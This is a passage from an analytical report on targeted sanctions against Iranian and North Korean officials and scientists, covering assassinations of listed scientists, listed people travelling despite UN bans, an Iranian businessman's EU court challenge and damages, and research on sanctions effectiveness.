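| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | March 2007 | UN list, then the SDN List in December 2012 |
| Mansour Asgari | 22 March 2019 | SDN List |
| Saeed Borji | 22 March 2019 | SDN List |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | 22 March 2019 | SDN List |
| Akbar Motallebizadeh | 22 March 2019 | SDN List |
| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | March 2020 | Entity List (export controls only) |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | 12 May 2025 | SDN List |
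| Ali Bakouei | 1 October 2025 | SDN List, apparently after his death |
| Amir Hossein Feghhi | None known | |
| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | None known | |
| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | None known | |

Six of the eleven were therefore on the SDN List when they died, and Tehranchi was on the Entity List. The United States seems to have sanctioned Bakouei more than three months after his death. The man the State Department listed in October had the same name, university and department as the man Israel had named among the dead in June.

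The killings continued in 2026. Strikes on 28 February killed SPND's former head, Mozaffarinia, and its head at the time, Jabal Ameli, according to Vaisi. Fuladvand died a month later, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). At least three of the five SPND people the United States listed in October 2025 were dead within six months.

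### Whether the lists helped the killers

In January 2012, days after a bomb killed another scientist in Tehran, an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the killers might have used the Council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists to choose their victims.

The sequence of events gives the claim some support. Gunmen or bombers attacked both defence ministry scientists whom the Council had named in 2007, wounding Abbasi-Davani in 2010 and killing Fakhrizadeh in 2020. The American lists also fit the pattern. Seddighi Saber died six weeks after the State Department publicly identified him as the head of an SPND explosives group. No photograph of Fuladvand has been published, but the October listing gave his name and exact job.

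Israel did not need the sanctions lists to identify or locate Iranian scientists. Neither of the two scientists killed in 2010, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, was on the UN list, and ten of the eleven whom Israel named in 2025 had never been on it either. Fuladvand was attacked in June 2025, more than three months before the United States listed him. The strikes also hit people where they lived or were staying, which required much better information than the American notices, since these give no street addresses for the scientists. According to Tahavori, Seddighi Saber survived a strike on his own home and died eleven days later at his father-in-law's house in the north.

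One of the officials at the 2019 briefing said the United States first learned some of the names from the nuclear archive that Israel took in 2018. Other names had been public for years. The Associated Press reported in 2011 that Iran itself had identified Hashemitabar to the IAEA, and a German newspaper named Seddighi Saber in 2012.

Four of the 14 people listed in 2019 were among the 11 people killed in June 2025, a far higher share than among SPND's staff as a whole. Most likely, the American and Israeli governments were both looking for senior scientists with weapons expertise, and partly in the same documents. The lists and the killings would then match closely even if Israel had not used the American sanctions notices.

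A list might still help an attacker justify killing a university professor, because it gives a public, official reason to regard him as a weapons scientist. It could also help a group with worse intelligence than Israel's. There is no public evidence that either happened in these cases, and Iran's broader complaint is more persuasive as an objection to publishing such names than as an explanation of how Israel found its targets.

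### Fear of sanctions and fear of death

The killings make it impossible to isolate the effect of a travel ban on Iranian scientists after 2010. The first of that year's attacks was in January, and the Security Council extended its travel ban to everyone on its list in June. For almost all the time the full ban was in force, the people it covered also had reason to fear assassination. A scientist who stopped going to conferences may have been unable to get a visa, afraid of being shot, or told by his security service to stay at home.

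The US listings do not provide a cleaner test of deterrence. Only 20 months passed between the March 2019 action and Fakhrizadeh's death, and the pandemic overlapped with about the last nine. There is also no good comparison group, because the scientists most likely to be sanctioned were also the most likely to be killed, while junior researchers outside the weapons program had less reason to fear either.

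The killings could distort the result in either direction. They may have frightened recruits away, in which case a researcher could credit sanctions with an effect caused by the killings. They may also have persuaded some young Iranians that their country needed a nuclear weapon, or made them want revenge, which could mask any deterrent effect of the sanctions. Salem and Shalev reported that the town of Asara hung banners in March 2026 honouring Mohammad Reza Kia, a little-known young nuclear scientist, as a martyr.

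Israel also addressed the audience of the 2019 briefing, with a threat that would have worried a graduate far more than missing a conference in Vienna. During the June 2025 war, it warned a large group of scientists on social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered informants rewards and safety, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included "the ranks that could replace them". In March 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had killed two more nuclear scientists in the preceding days, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026).

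The attack of June 2025 killed Fuladvand's wife, but in October, in the last months of his own life, the State Department still described him as SPND's head of research. He may have stayed out of conviction, or because he was not free to leave. In either case, an American asset freeze was unlikely to add enough pressure to make him leave.

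## Listed people who travelled anyway

The American listings of 2019 relied on stigma to keep Iranian scientists at home, whereas a UN travel ban legally binds governments rather than the traveller. If a country admits a listed general, that country has broken the ban. Several people on the UN's lists have travelled abroad anyway, some with permission and some without it.

### How a government stops a listed traveller

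Enforcement usually begins with the visa application. The UN ban bars governments from granting visas to listed North Koreans, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN allows N.Koreans to travel to Vietnam* (2019). A consular officer checks the applicant's name, date of birth and passport number against the government's watch list, which includes the UN's names, and refuses the visa if they match.

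Airlines also check that passengers have the visas they need, because an airline usually has to fly home anyone who is turned away and may be fined as well. Many airlines send passport details to the destination country before the flight lands, and some governments use them to stop a passenger from boarding. On arrival, a border officer scans the passport against the watch list again. Interpol, the international police organisation, helps these officers by circulating notices about many people under UN sanctions.

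These checks all depend on the details in the list. In Bahamas Customs' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends Nine Entries on Its Sanctions List*, several North Korean entries lack a passport number, a birthplace or an address. The entry for Ri Man Gon, a former munitions minister, gives a passport that expired in April 2016. The passport number starts with the letters "PO", but in the copy of EU law on the website Eurlexa it starts with a P and a zero. An exact-match search would treat these as two different passports.

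Names can also make listed people hard to identify. News reports about one Iranian general's trips spell his surname Soleimani, Soleymani and Suleimani. Software can allow for such variants, but a loose search for a common Korean name with no date of birth will also stop many people who aren't listed, and an officer who has seen a dozen false alarms may wave the next traveller through.

A diplomatic passport can remove the consular check, because many countries waive visas for holders of each other's diplomatic passports. It does not exempt the holder from a UN ban, but a border officer may hesitate to turn back an official whom the officer's own foreign ministry has invited. These checks will not stop a visitor whom the host government wants to admit.

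### Permission to travel

UN sanctions committees routinely allow listed people to travel for medical or religious reasons, or for peace talks and court proceedings, according to a review of UN sanctions in the Cyber Policy Portal database. Some sanctions require the committee to approve each trip, while others require only that it be notified, and the trip can go ahead unless the committee objects within a set time.

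After the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council could allow listed Iranians to travel for humanitarian need, "including religious obligations", according to United Nations guidance. This would cover a pilgrimage to Mecca. The Council could also allow trips that furthered the aims of resolution 2231, for example where Article XV of the IAEA's statute applied. That article gives delegates to the agency the legal immunities they need to do their work.

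Since snapback, the 1737 committee has again been responsible for decisions on travel exemptions, but without a chair it may be unable to handle a request from a listed Iranian who wants to go to Mecca.

The North Korean committee can grant exemptions on much the same grounds. When the Security Council ordered states to expel North Koreans working for listed organisations, it also made an exception for UN business, so that the government's representatives could still reach UN headquarters in New York.

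Who may apply for an exemption depends on the sanctions. According to United Nations guidance, a person listed under the Sudan sanctions can write to the committee himself, or the state where he lives can write for him. In the best-known North Korean cases, the host country applied. An exemption can still fail if nobody tells the police along the route, and the review in the Cyber Policy Portal database recommended that states inform international law enforcement agencies whenever a committee grants one.

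### Abbasi-Davani in Vienna

Iran put Abbasi-Davani in charge of its atomic energy organisation in 2011, when he had been under a binding UN travel ban for less than a year. The head of that organisation normally leads Iran's delegation to the IAEA's General Conference, which meets in Vienna each September. Abbasi-Davani addressed the conference in 2011 and 2012.

He was under both UN and EU travel bans, so Austria had two duties to keep him out. As host of the IAEA, it also had a duty to let delegates from the agency's member states attend. The UN resolutions allowed for this conflict by naming Article XV as a ground for exemption. EU law similarly lets a government admit a listed person if a treaty on diplomatic immunities requires it, but the government must inform the other EU member states.

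His visits were therefore probably lawful, although it is unclear whether Austria asked the UN committee to approve each one. They do not seem to have caused a public dispute over the ban or had consequences for him or Austria. Governments that wanted Iran to answer the inspectors' questions had little reason to exclude the official responsible for the program.

The exemption made the ban less restrictive for him, because he could still travel to Vienna, probably the most important foreign city for a man in his job. A physicist in one of Iran's secret weapons groups would not have been in the delegation and so could not have entered Austria this way.

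### Soleimani in Moscow

Qasem Soleimani, the Qods Force commander, reportedly flew to Moscow on 24 July 2015, ten days after negotiators agreed the nuclear deal. He had been under the UN's full travel ban for five years.

Fox News' *Iranian general defies international travel sanctions* (2015) cites Western intelligence sources as saying that the general arrived from Tehran on a commercial flight at 6:50 a.m. on a Friday and left at 10:25 p.m. that Sunday. According to Iran Times, an unnamed Iranian official also gave Reuters an account of the trip.

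The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2015), which opposed the nuclear deal, matched the flight numbers to two Aeroflot flights that Iran Air also sold seats on. Its tracking data show that the planes flew, but not that Soleimani was aboard. If he was, he travelled on a large international airline, and passenger screening did not stop him. The Russian government controls Aeroflot and wanted to see him, so the airline had little reason to turn him away.

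Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, said that an Iranian military commander under a UN travel ban could lawfully have visited Russia only with an exemption from the sanctions committee. "To our knowledge no such exemption was granted, and we would know," she told reporters, according to The Moscow Times' *Iran Military Commander May Have Visited Russia, Defying UN Travel Ban* (2015).

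The State Department then said outright that the trip had violated the ban. It had complained to Russian officials but had received no answer, and it planned to ask the Security Council to investigate, according to UNIAN's *U.S. accuses Russia of violating UN Security Council resolutions*.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied on 14 August that Soleimani had been in Moscow "last week", according to *Russia: Top Iranian commander did not visit Moscow 'last week'* (2015). The reported visit was almost three weeks earlier, so his denial did not rule it out.

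Iran Times was puzzled by the outcry, because Soleimani had often been to Iraq and Syria, and at least once to Lebanon, without causing one. The UN's experts on the Iran sanctions had published photographs of him in all three countries that June, but no government had reported a violation, according to *Iran: U.S. 'concerned' Quds commander visited Russia, violating UN ban*. The Moscow trip probably drew more attention because the US Congress was reviewing the nuclear deal that summer, and the deal's opponents could cite the trip as evidence that Iran and Russia would not keep to UN rules. Russia was also a permanent member of the Security Council, which had imposed the ban. In Iraq, by contrast, Soleimani was helping militias fight the Islamic State, which the United States was also fighting.

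Neither Soleimani nor Russia seems to have suffered any penalty beyond the complaints. Soleimani appeared in Aleppo after Syrian government and Iranian-led forces had taken most of the city in late 2016. The Middle East Institute's *Iran’s Quds Force Commander Spotted in War-Torn Aleppo* records that the State Department again said nobody had asked for an exemption and promised to raise the matter in the Council. In a later article about another trip to Moscow, the institute wrote that neither Washington nor the UN had taken serious measures to make him obey the ban.

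Qassem Soleimani often travelled to Syria, Iraq and Lebanon in the years after his listing, according to the US military's Institute for National Strategic Studies. He died outside Baghdad's airport, though Iraq should have refused him entry under the travel ban.

### Choe Hwi at the Winter Olympics

Choe Hwi chaired North Korea's National Sports Guidance Committee and had been on the UN list since 2 June 2017. In February 2018, North Korea included him in a delegation of 22 to the Winter Olympics, which opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February.

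South Korea asked the UN committee for an exemption on the Wednesday, according to Global News' *United Nations allows sanctioned North Korean official to travel*. The committee's Dutch chair sent members a draft approval letter the same day and gave them until 3 p.m. on Thursday to object. Diplomats confirmed that day that the committee had granted the exemption, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Approval took about a day, much less than the committee normally allows for objections to a new listing.

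Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and the most famous member of the delegation, did not need an exemption. She was under American sanctions but not the UN's, as VOA explained, so South Korea had no international duty to keep her out. The committee did let the whole delegation take home luxury goods that the sanctions would otherwise have kept out of North Korea.

Neither Choe nor South Korea faced penalties for the visit, because the committee had authorised it. Choe remained listed and would have needed permission again for another trip.

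The committee used the same procedure for larger meetings. It granted exemptions for Kim Jong Un's summits with President Trump in Singapore that June and in Hanoi in February 2019. Free Malaysia Today reported that Vietnam asked for a blanket exemption for all the listed officials in the North Korean delegation, and that none of the 15 Council members objected.

Jo Yong Won, a close aide to Kim whom the UN had listed on the same day as Choe, was on the train to Hanoi, according to ThePrint. He has since travelled abroad several times in very different conditions.

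### Kim Jong Un's delegations to Russia and China

When Kim Jong Un met President Putin at a Russian space launch centre in September 2023, he brought at least four officials under UN travel bans. Asia Business Daily's *Sanctioned North Korean Official's Visit to Russia* identifies them as Ri Pyong Chol, Kim Jong Sik, Jo Chun Ryong and Jang Chang Ha. The UN had listed all four because of North Korea's weapons programs, and Russia had voted for both resolutions that named them.

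South Korea's foreign ministry called the trip a violation, since the men had no exemption. One of its officials said Seoul could give the UN committee information about the journey and urge its Panel of Experts to investigate. A month later, Russia's ambassador at large, Oleg Burmistrov, said Moscow "strictly adheres" to its UN obligations on North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *Russia does not violate UN sanctions against NK* (2023). Russia's veto closed the panel the following spring.

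Kim Jong Sik, by then first vice director of North Korea's munitions department, returned to Russia in August 2024 for an international arms fair in Moscow, this time without his leader. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) treats the visit as part of a wider effort to expand military cooperation after the two countries signed a treaty that June. A travel ban should deny missile officials professional opportunities like this fair.

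Jo Yong Won is the clearest recent example of a listed person travelling to China. He accompanied Kim Jong Un to Beijing in September 2025 for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War, and to the Chinese border city of Dandong on 24 October 2026. *详解金正恩“高规格”访华团* (2026), a profile of Kim's entourage in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), mentions both trips.

On 1 December 2026 he was in Beijing again for Kim's state visit. He stood near the front of the North Korean line at the welcoming ceremony and sat on Kim's side of the table in talks with President Xi Jinping. The delegation went home on 4 December after touring Tianjin's port and a dairy factory, according to Zwirko (2026), in *Kim Jong Un returns to North Korea after four-day state visit*.

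Jo holds one of the most senior posts in the ruling party and oversees the department that handles appointments and discipline. He remains under the 2017 travel ban, according to AsiaOne's *Who is accompanying Kim Jong-un on his state visit to China?* (2026). Kim Yo Jong also sat at the table in Beijing, but the UN has not listed her.

It is unclear whether China asked the UN committee to permit any of these trips by Jo. If it did not, it broke a rule that it had voted for. Neither Jo nor China is publicly known to have been penalised for the 2025 visit.

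Few prominent military figures went to Beijing in December. Analysts quoted by AsiaOne said this was because the visit was mainly about relations between the two ruling parties. Jo's presence suggests that China is no more careful about the ban than Russia.

These trips are especially hard to prevent because North Korea borders both Russia and China. Kim's train can reach either without crossing a third country or involving an airline. The passport in Jo's UN entry expired in June 2023, so he must have travelled on a different document, if he used one at all. Border guards with orders to admit him would not have needed to see one.

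### What a ban still does

Soleimani's known destinations were places where a government or an armed group wanted his help. Listed North Koreans have also found willing hosts in Russia and China. Most other countries have less to gain from such visitors and more to lose by admitting them. Vietnam and South Korea both wanted their guests to come, but asked the committee first. A ban therefore limits where listed people can go, even if it cannot stop them travelling.

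The ban also lets negotiators offer exemptions as a concession. In 2018 and 2019, any of the 15 Council members could have objected to listed officials attending the Olympics and the summits, or demanded something in return. An exemption is convenient to offer because it covers a single trip and leaves the listing in place. Exemptions became less valuable to North Korea once Russia and China were letting its officials in without any public sign of the committee's permission, since Kim could hold summits there without its help.

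Exemptions mostly go to people whose presence a government needs. South Korea had good reason to seek one for Choe because turning him away could have spoiled a diplomatic opening. Few governments would do the same for a junior missile engineer who wanted to attend a conference, and he could not easily argue that his trip served the aims of a UN resolution. He would have the best chance of travelling lawfully for medical or religious reasons, or if he were promoted to a post senior enough for his leader to take him along.

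## An Iranian businessman who challenged his listing in the European courts

Soleimani and Jo Yong Won could travel despite their bans because foreign governments wanted to receive them. Fereydoun Mahmoudian, an Iranian businessman whose company bought its equipment in Europe, had to ask judges to lift the sanctions against him. He won in 2012 but stayed on the EU list for another 21 months, and eventually received €71,000 in damages.

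### The accusation

On 26 July 2010 the Council of the European Union listed Mahmoudian and Fulmen, the Tehran electrical company in which he was the majority shareholder. The Council accused Fulmen, in a single sentence, of helping to install electrical equipment at Fordow, a uranium enrichment site near Qom, before the site became public knowledge in 2009. The only reason it gave for listing Mahmoudian was "Director of Fulmen". The listings barred him from entering the EU and froze any property he or Fulmen had there.

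According to the EU General Court's judgment (2012), the Council got details of his passport and nationality wrong and did not notify him individually of his listing. He found out anyway, and in August asked the Council to reconsider and to show him its evidence. He sued in September without waiting for a reply. In October the Council refused to remove him from the list and said it had relied only on the reasons it had already published.

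Fulmen denied any part in Iran's nuclear program. An outsider would have had trouble checking this, because a contractor at a secret site would leave few public traces.

### Why the Council lost

The judges distinguished between the reasons for a listing, which tell a person what he is accused of, and the evidence that the accusation is true. They accepted the Council's reasons as adequate, because even one sentence had allowed Fulmen to understand and deny the charge. They also rejected the complaint that the Council had concealed its evidence. The Council's admission that its file contained nothing else had helped Mahmoudian's case.

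At the hearing in November 2011, the Council argued that it did not have to prove the accusation. It said the judges should check only whether its reasons were "probable", and that they were, because Fulmen was a long-established electrical company with a large workforce. On that reasoning, the Council could have listed any big electrical contractor in Iran. The judges disagreed and insisted that the Council provide concrete evidence.

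The Council also pointed out that a member government had proposed the listing. The judges replied that the Council had made the decision, so it had to ask that government for proof if it had none of its own.

The Council next argued that the evidence came from confidential sources. The General Court accepted that this might justify withholding material from Mahmoudian and his lawyers, but not from the judges. The Council could not base a listing on intelligence that a government would not let the court see.

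Finally, the Council argued that it could not be expected to prove clandestine conduct. The judges agreed that secrecy might sometimes lower the standard of proof, but said that the Council still had to provide some proof.

The judges annulled both listings on 21 March 2012 because the Council had given them nothing to review. They found that the Council had not shown Fulmen was at Fordow, without ruling on whether it had been there. Mahmoudian also said he was no longer a director of the company, but the judges did not need to settle that.

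His job title might not have justified his listing anyway. In 2014 the same court annulled the listings of two Iranian bankers, Ahmad Azizi and Ali Sedghi, whom the Council had listed only because they held posts at the British subsidiary of a listed bank, according to Brick Court Chambers' *European Court annuls EU sanctions listing of 2 Iranian bankers* (2014). The United States has more freedom to list people for their position in an organisation, as it did with most of the SPND staff it named in 2019.

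Mahmoudian's money stayed frozen after he won, because under EU law an annulled sanctions regulation remains in force until the time for an appeal runs out or the appeal fails. The Council appealed in June 2012, again relying on the confidentiality of its sources. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 28 November 2013, four months after its ruling in the Kadi case. The Council won a similar case the same day, when the court upheld the freeze on Kala Naft, a company that bought equipment for Iran's oil industry, according to a press release from the European Court of Justice (2013). The Council took Fulmen off the list that December, almost three and a half years after adding it.

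### What the listing cost

A person regains the use of his property when a freeze ends. His lasting losses come from being unable to use it during the freeze and from losing customers, banks and suppliers. To recover those losses from the EU, he must prove that the Council seriously broke the law, that he suffered actual damage, and that the breach caused that damage.

Another Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, had already become the first to win money for a wrongful EU listing, in 2014, according to Barakatt, writing for the American Society of International Law. The National Law Review's *European Court of Justice Judgment on Damages for Unlawful European Union Sanctions* reports that the company had asked for about €7.7 million and received €50,000. After the Court of Justice upheld that award in 2017, the Council stopped disputing that it had committed a serious breach in Fulmen's case.

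Fulmen asked for €11,009,560 for financial losses and €100,000 for damage to its reputation. The General Court (2019) considered each claim for financial loss separately and rejected them all.

| Loss claimed | Amount | Why the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Advance to SED, an Austrian supplier that became insolvent | €3,090,636 | No proof of the debt, or that the listing had kept Fulmen from recovering it |
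| Fall in net income | €2,932,367 | Fulmen had left the figure out of its application |
| New contracts in Iran | €2,838,897 | No proof that Fulmen had bid for any and lost because of the listing |
| Four cancelled contracts in Iran | €771,577 | No proof that suppliers had refused to deliver |
| Exclusive right to distribute Omicron's products | €526,974 | No support for the sales and profit margin it assumed |
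| Rebuilding ties with five other partners | €500,000 | An arbitrary estimate of future costs |
| Sale of its stake in a French subsidiary | €244,109 | No proof of the loss or its cause |
| Fees for buying back shares in six Iranian companies | €105,000 | A hypothetical future cost |

Part of the problem was how Fulmen presented its case. It relied on a report it had commissioned from French accountants, which did not include the documents behind the figures. For the French subsidiary, Codefa, it submitted 114 pages of papers without telling the judges where to look. An invoice meant to show the cost of selling the stake in 2010 actually concerned its purchase in 2009.

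The causes of Fulmen's decline were also hard to separate. Its share of the Iranian electricity market fell from 10.69% in the eight years before the listing to 2.70% while it was listed. But investment in that market had started to fall before the listing in July 2010. In the 2011/2012 financial year, Fulmen won contracts worth more than twice as much as in 2010/2011. The United States imposed its own sanctions on Fulmen in 2011, which were still in force when the EU case ended.

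A customer may also be unable to prove that a bank dropped it because of sanctions, although this is one of the most common ways in which sanctions do harm. On 2 September 2010, less than six weeks after the listing, Société Générale gave Codefa sixty days' notice that it would close the account, and cancelled an €80,000 overdraft. The listing is the obvious explanation, but the bank's letter did not mention it, and the judges would not assume a connection. A bank that drops a customer to avoid trouble has little reason to put its motive in writing.

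The judges were more sympathetic to Fulmen's claim about its reputation. They said that a listing attracts more attention than its later annulment, especially outside the EU, and that the Council had made a grave accusation without evidence. They also found no sign that the Council had ever checked whether the accusation was true, even after losing in 2012. They awarded Fulmen €50,000, less than 0.5% of the total it had sought.

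Mahmoudian brought a separate claim and received €71,000 for injury to his reputation and disruption to his daily life, according to Tehran Bureau's *Fulmen v Council of the European Union*. The court rejected his financial claims as unproven or inadmissible. *ECJ dismisses challenge to damages by Mahmoudian*, by the barrister Maya Lester (2021), also mentions €500 a month. The award would add up to €71,000 if the judges gave him €50,000 for his reputation, the same as Fulmen, and €500 for the disruption in each of the 42 calendar months in which he was listed.

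His claim also covered the ban on entering the EU, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Asunto T-406/15* (2019). But the General Court held at the time that it could award damages only for the regulations that froze property, not for the foreign-policy decision behind them, which contained the entry ban. He probably got nothing for the trips he could not make. The Court of Justice rejected this limit in another case in 2020. It still dismissed his appeal in November 2021 and ordered him to pay the Council's costs, according to its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 November 2021* (2021). Lester (2021) reports in *ECJ rejects appeal against Fulmen damages judgment* that Fulmen's appeal also failed.

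Some others received even less than €71,000. According to Counsel's *Jannatian v European Council*, the General Court refused to compensate Mahmoud Jannatian, another Iranian whom the EU had listed unlawfully, because it considered the finding in his favour sufficient.

Fulmen's accountants had an incentive to overstate the company's losses, so €11 million is better read as an upper estimate. Even if they overstated the figure tenfold, the listing cost Mahmoudian's company about €1.1 million, more than twenty times what it recovered. Few of the weapons scientists on the UN and American lists had foreign business ties to lose, such as a French subsidiary or an Austrian supplier.

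### How the Council repaired other listings

The Council never put Fulmen back on the list after 2013, although it was free to do so if it found evidence. It did relist Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, one of Iran's leading engineering schools.

The Council first listed the university in December 2012, accusing it of providing laboratories to companies that worked on centrifuges. The General Court annulled that listing in July 2014 because the Council had not proved the accusation. The Council relisted the university on 7 November 2014. The university challenged the relisting, and the General Court (2016) decided the case.

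According to the headnote to *Sharif University of Technology v Council (Judgment)*, the Council this time relied on the university's military research and on a rule that allowed the EU to list supporters of Iran's government. The Council no longer had to prove what had happened inside particular laboratories, because it could point to the university's cooperation agreements with military bodies, which are much easier to document. The university lost in April 2016, and its claim for damages also failed.

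The Council similarly relisted Bank Refah Kargaran, an Iranian bank, by November 2013, after the bank had won an annulment that September. The Court of Justice finally rejected the bank's claim for damages in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 6 October 2020* (2020). The Council had originally given the bank inadequate reasons, but the judges did not consider that mistake serious enough, by itself, to justify compensation.

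After a court defeat, the Council can therefore either produce better grounds for a listing or let the name go. The university's second listing was also more informative than its first, because it told other Iranian universities which kinds of cooperation might put them at risk. But the change of grounds had a drawback. The Council had failed to prove a specific accusation about nuclear work, and it kept the university under sanctions by switching to a broader one that was easier to prove.

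### If the UN had listed him

If Mahmoudian had been on the 1737 list instead, he could have petitioned the UN's Focal Point for Delisting, but nobody there could have struck out an unsupported accusation. Even with a state's support, his petition would have gone to a sanctions committee, where any member could block it without proving anything. The same is true for North Koreans on the 1718 list.

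At the EU courts in Luxembourg, the Council had to defend its accusation or lose the case. A petitioner on either of the UN's weapons lists has no independent reviewer. He has to persuade governments to change their minds, and he stays on the list if they do not respond.

He could still sue over the EU's copy of his UN listing, as Kadi did. If he won, European banks could release his money. But his name would remain on the UN list, and every country outside the EU would still have to freeze his property and refuse him entry.

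### Secret evidence and open evidence

Governments have good reasons to want to rely on secret evidence. Proof that a company wired an underground enrichment plant might come from an employee whom Iran would imprison or kill if it identified him. The government with the best intelligence may also refuse to share it with 26 others, let alone with a court. If the EU could list only people whose work it could document openly, it would tend to miss the scientists and suppliers who were best at hiding their work. Since the Fulmen ruling, the Council has often defended its listings with press reports and company websites, which contain more information about public officials than about physicists in secret laboratories.

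Secret evidence also makes listing faster, because a government that needs only its own intelligence and approval can act before a trader moves his money.

The first argument for open evidence is that it reduces the risk of error. The Council accepted one government's accusation against Fulmen without asking for proof, and kept the company on the list for more than three years. If that government had confused Fulmen with another contractor, probably nobody in Brussels would have noticed. Unsupported listings also weaken deterrence. An Iranian engineer who believes that the EU lists companies on rumour has less reason to turn down work at a nuclear site, since refusing it may not keep him off the list. Foreign governments and banks are also more likely to act on a listing that a court has reviewed and upheld.

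Requiring the Council to prove its case slows sanctions less than it might seem. The judges did not object to the EU freezing Mahmoudian's property without warning. They let the Council hand over its evidence after a first freeze, provided it does so as soon as possible, so the freeze can still take a trader by surprise.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a fair hearing, but judges can examine material that the listed person does not see. The 2012 ruling left this possibility open, and the General Court has had a formal procedure for it since 2015. A person in Mahmoudian's position would still be at a serious disadvantage, having to answer evidence he could not read, but he would at least know that someone other than his accusers had read it. The procedure works only if the government holding the intelligence trusts the court enough to hand it over, and no government did so in Mahmoudian's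 case.

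## What research on many sanctions cases found, and how these six compare

Abbasi-Davani kept working for Iran's nuclear program after he was listed, and Mahmoudian went to court to end his own listing. Neither man's experience shows how often sanctions work. The largest study of how often UN sanctions work comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials who began work in 2009. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports the group's finding that UN sanctions were effective at constraining or signalling to a target about 27% of the time, but at coercing one only 10% of the time. Thomas Biersteker, a political scientist in Geneva, helped lead the project.

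### How the Consortium judged success

The Consortium's database covers 23 sets of UN sanctions from 1991 to 2014, according to *Targeted Sanctions*, from the Graduate Institute, Geneva. Iran and North Korea are among them, but most of the others concern civil wars, coups or terrorism. The overall rates therefore depend far more on cases like Angola, Liberia and Somalia than on cases involving weapons programs.

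The researchers divided the 23 cases into 63 episodes. Under the codebook of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a new episode generally starts when a Security Council resolution changes the type of sanctions, their target or their purpose. For each episode, the researchers recorded whom the Council wanted to influence, choosing from twelve categories such as the whole government, a rebel faction or "individual targets", which includes companies. They also recorded how many months the Council took to name the first targets after it decided to allow personal sanctions. It took almost three years for North Korea and named targets immediately for Iran.

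The researchers scored each purpose separately, so sanctions that failed to coerce a government could still count as constraining it. They had to judge how much the sanctions had contributed to an outcome, as well as whether it was the one the Council wanted. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) calls this "the most difficult analytical aspect of the exercise". In all 56 episodes coded by then, UN sanctions had operated alongside other measures, such as negotiations, peacekeeping or threats of force.

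The results changed a good deal between that early report and the final version.

| Purpose | Effective, 2012 (56 episodes) | Effective, final version (63 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |

The seven extra episodes can't explain most of the drop. Even if sanctions had constrained no one in any of them, the rate would have fallen only to about 37%, assuming that nearly every episode had constraint as a purpose. The researchers must also have revised many of their earlier judgements. They had warned that the 2012 figures were preliminary, but the size of the revision shows how much the rates depend on expert opinion. The coercion rate is also based on only about six successes (10% of 63 episodes), so changing the verdict on three episodes would move it by about five percentage points.

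### Why the rates do not apply to one person

An episode's score covers everything the Council did in that period. For Iran, that included bans on nuclear and missile trade as well as the personal listings. If inspectors stopped a shipment of carbon fibre, the sanctions could count as constraining Iran even if the personal listings had not affected any listed engineer. Some of the clearest successes at constraining targets had little to do with personal penalties. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite Liberia and Sierra Leone, where sanctions cut armed groups off from income such as diamond sales.

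Biersteker and van Bergeijk also report that a single type of UN sanction, such as a travel ban, was never effective when the Council imposed it alone. Effective episodes combined three or four types on average. This is a reason to doubt that a travel ban would work by itself, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The UN's most common package combines an arms embargo, a travel ban and an asset freeze, so there were probably few episodes with a travel ban alone.

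A good score for signalling does not mean that anyone was deterred. The codebook defines signalling by how clearly the Council communicated a norm and how stigmatised the target felt. An Iranian graduate could understand the message and still take a nuclear or missile job. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird, 2023), a study of sanctions on organised crime, treats influencing people who are not yet on a list as a separate goal, called "shape". The Consortium has no separate rate for that goal.

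The data also stop too early for much of this history. The researchers judged effectiveness as of January 2014, when the UN had listed only 12 of the 80 North Koreans now on its list and had not removed any Iranians under the nuclear deal. Four of the six cases here lie partly or wholly outside the study, because the United States listed Khan's associates and the SPND scientists, the EU listed Mahmoudian, and most of the journeys by listed people were after 2014. An update to the data was due in 2025–26 at Ghent University, according to the Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*.

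Researchers disagree about whether targeted sanctions work less well than broad ones. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think the difference is small. They compare the Consortium's overall average of 22% with a success rate of 33% in the Peterson Institute for International Economics' database of almost 200 sanctions cases, both broad and targeted. But the Consortium's average includes success at constraining and signalling, whereas the Peterson figure is for achieving policy goals. The Peterson figure is more comparable to the Consortium's 10% for coercion, which makes targeted sanctions look much worse. K4D's *Imposing Sanctions on Individuals* (2022), a review of the evidence, reports a consensus that targeted sanctions achieve their goals less often than broad ones and have little power to force major policy changes. According to the review, they are more promising as a way to limit a person's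 resources, particularly in combination with other measures.

### Studies that look at individuals

A few researchers have studied listed people instead of whole countries. *The Design and Impacts of Individual Sanctions* (Portela and Van Laer, 2022) describes a study by the peace researchers Wallensteen and Grusell of 450 people on eight UN lists connected with armed conflicts. Wallensteen and Grusell estimated that 20% to 34% of targets complied with the Security Council's demands, no better than for other kinds of sanctions. That is higher than the Consortium's 10%, but a rebel may comply because he is losing a war, and a compliance rate alone can't separate that from the effect of his listing.

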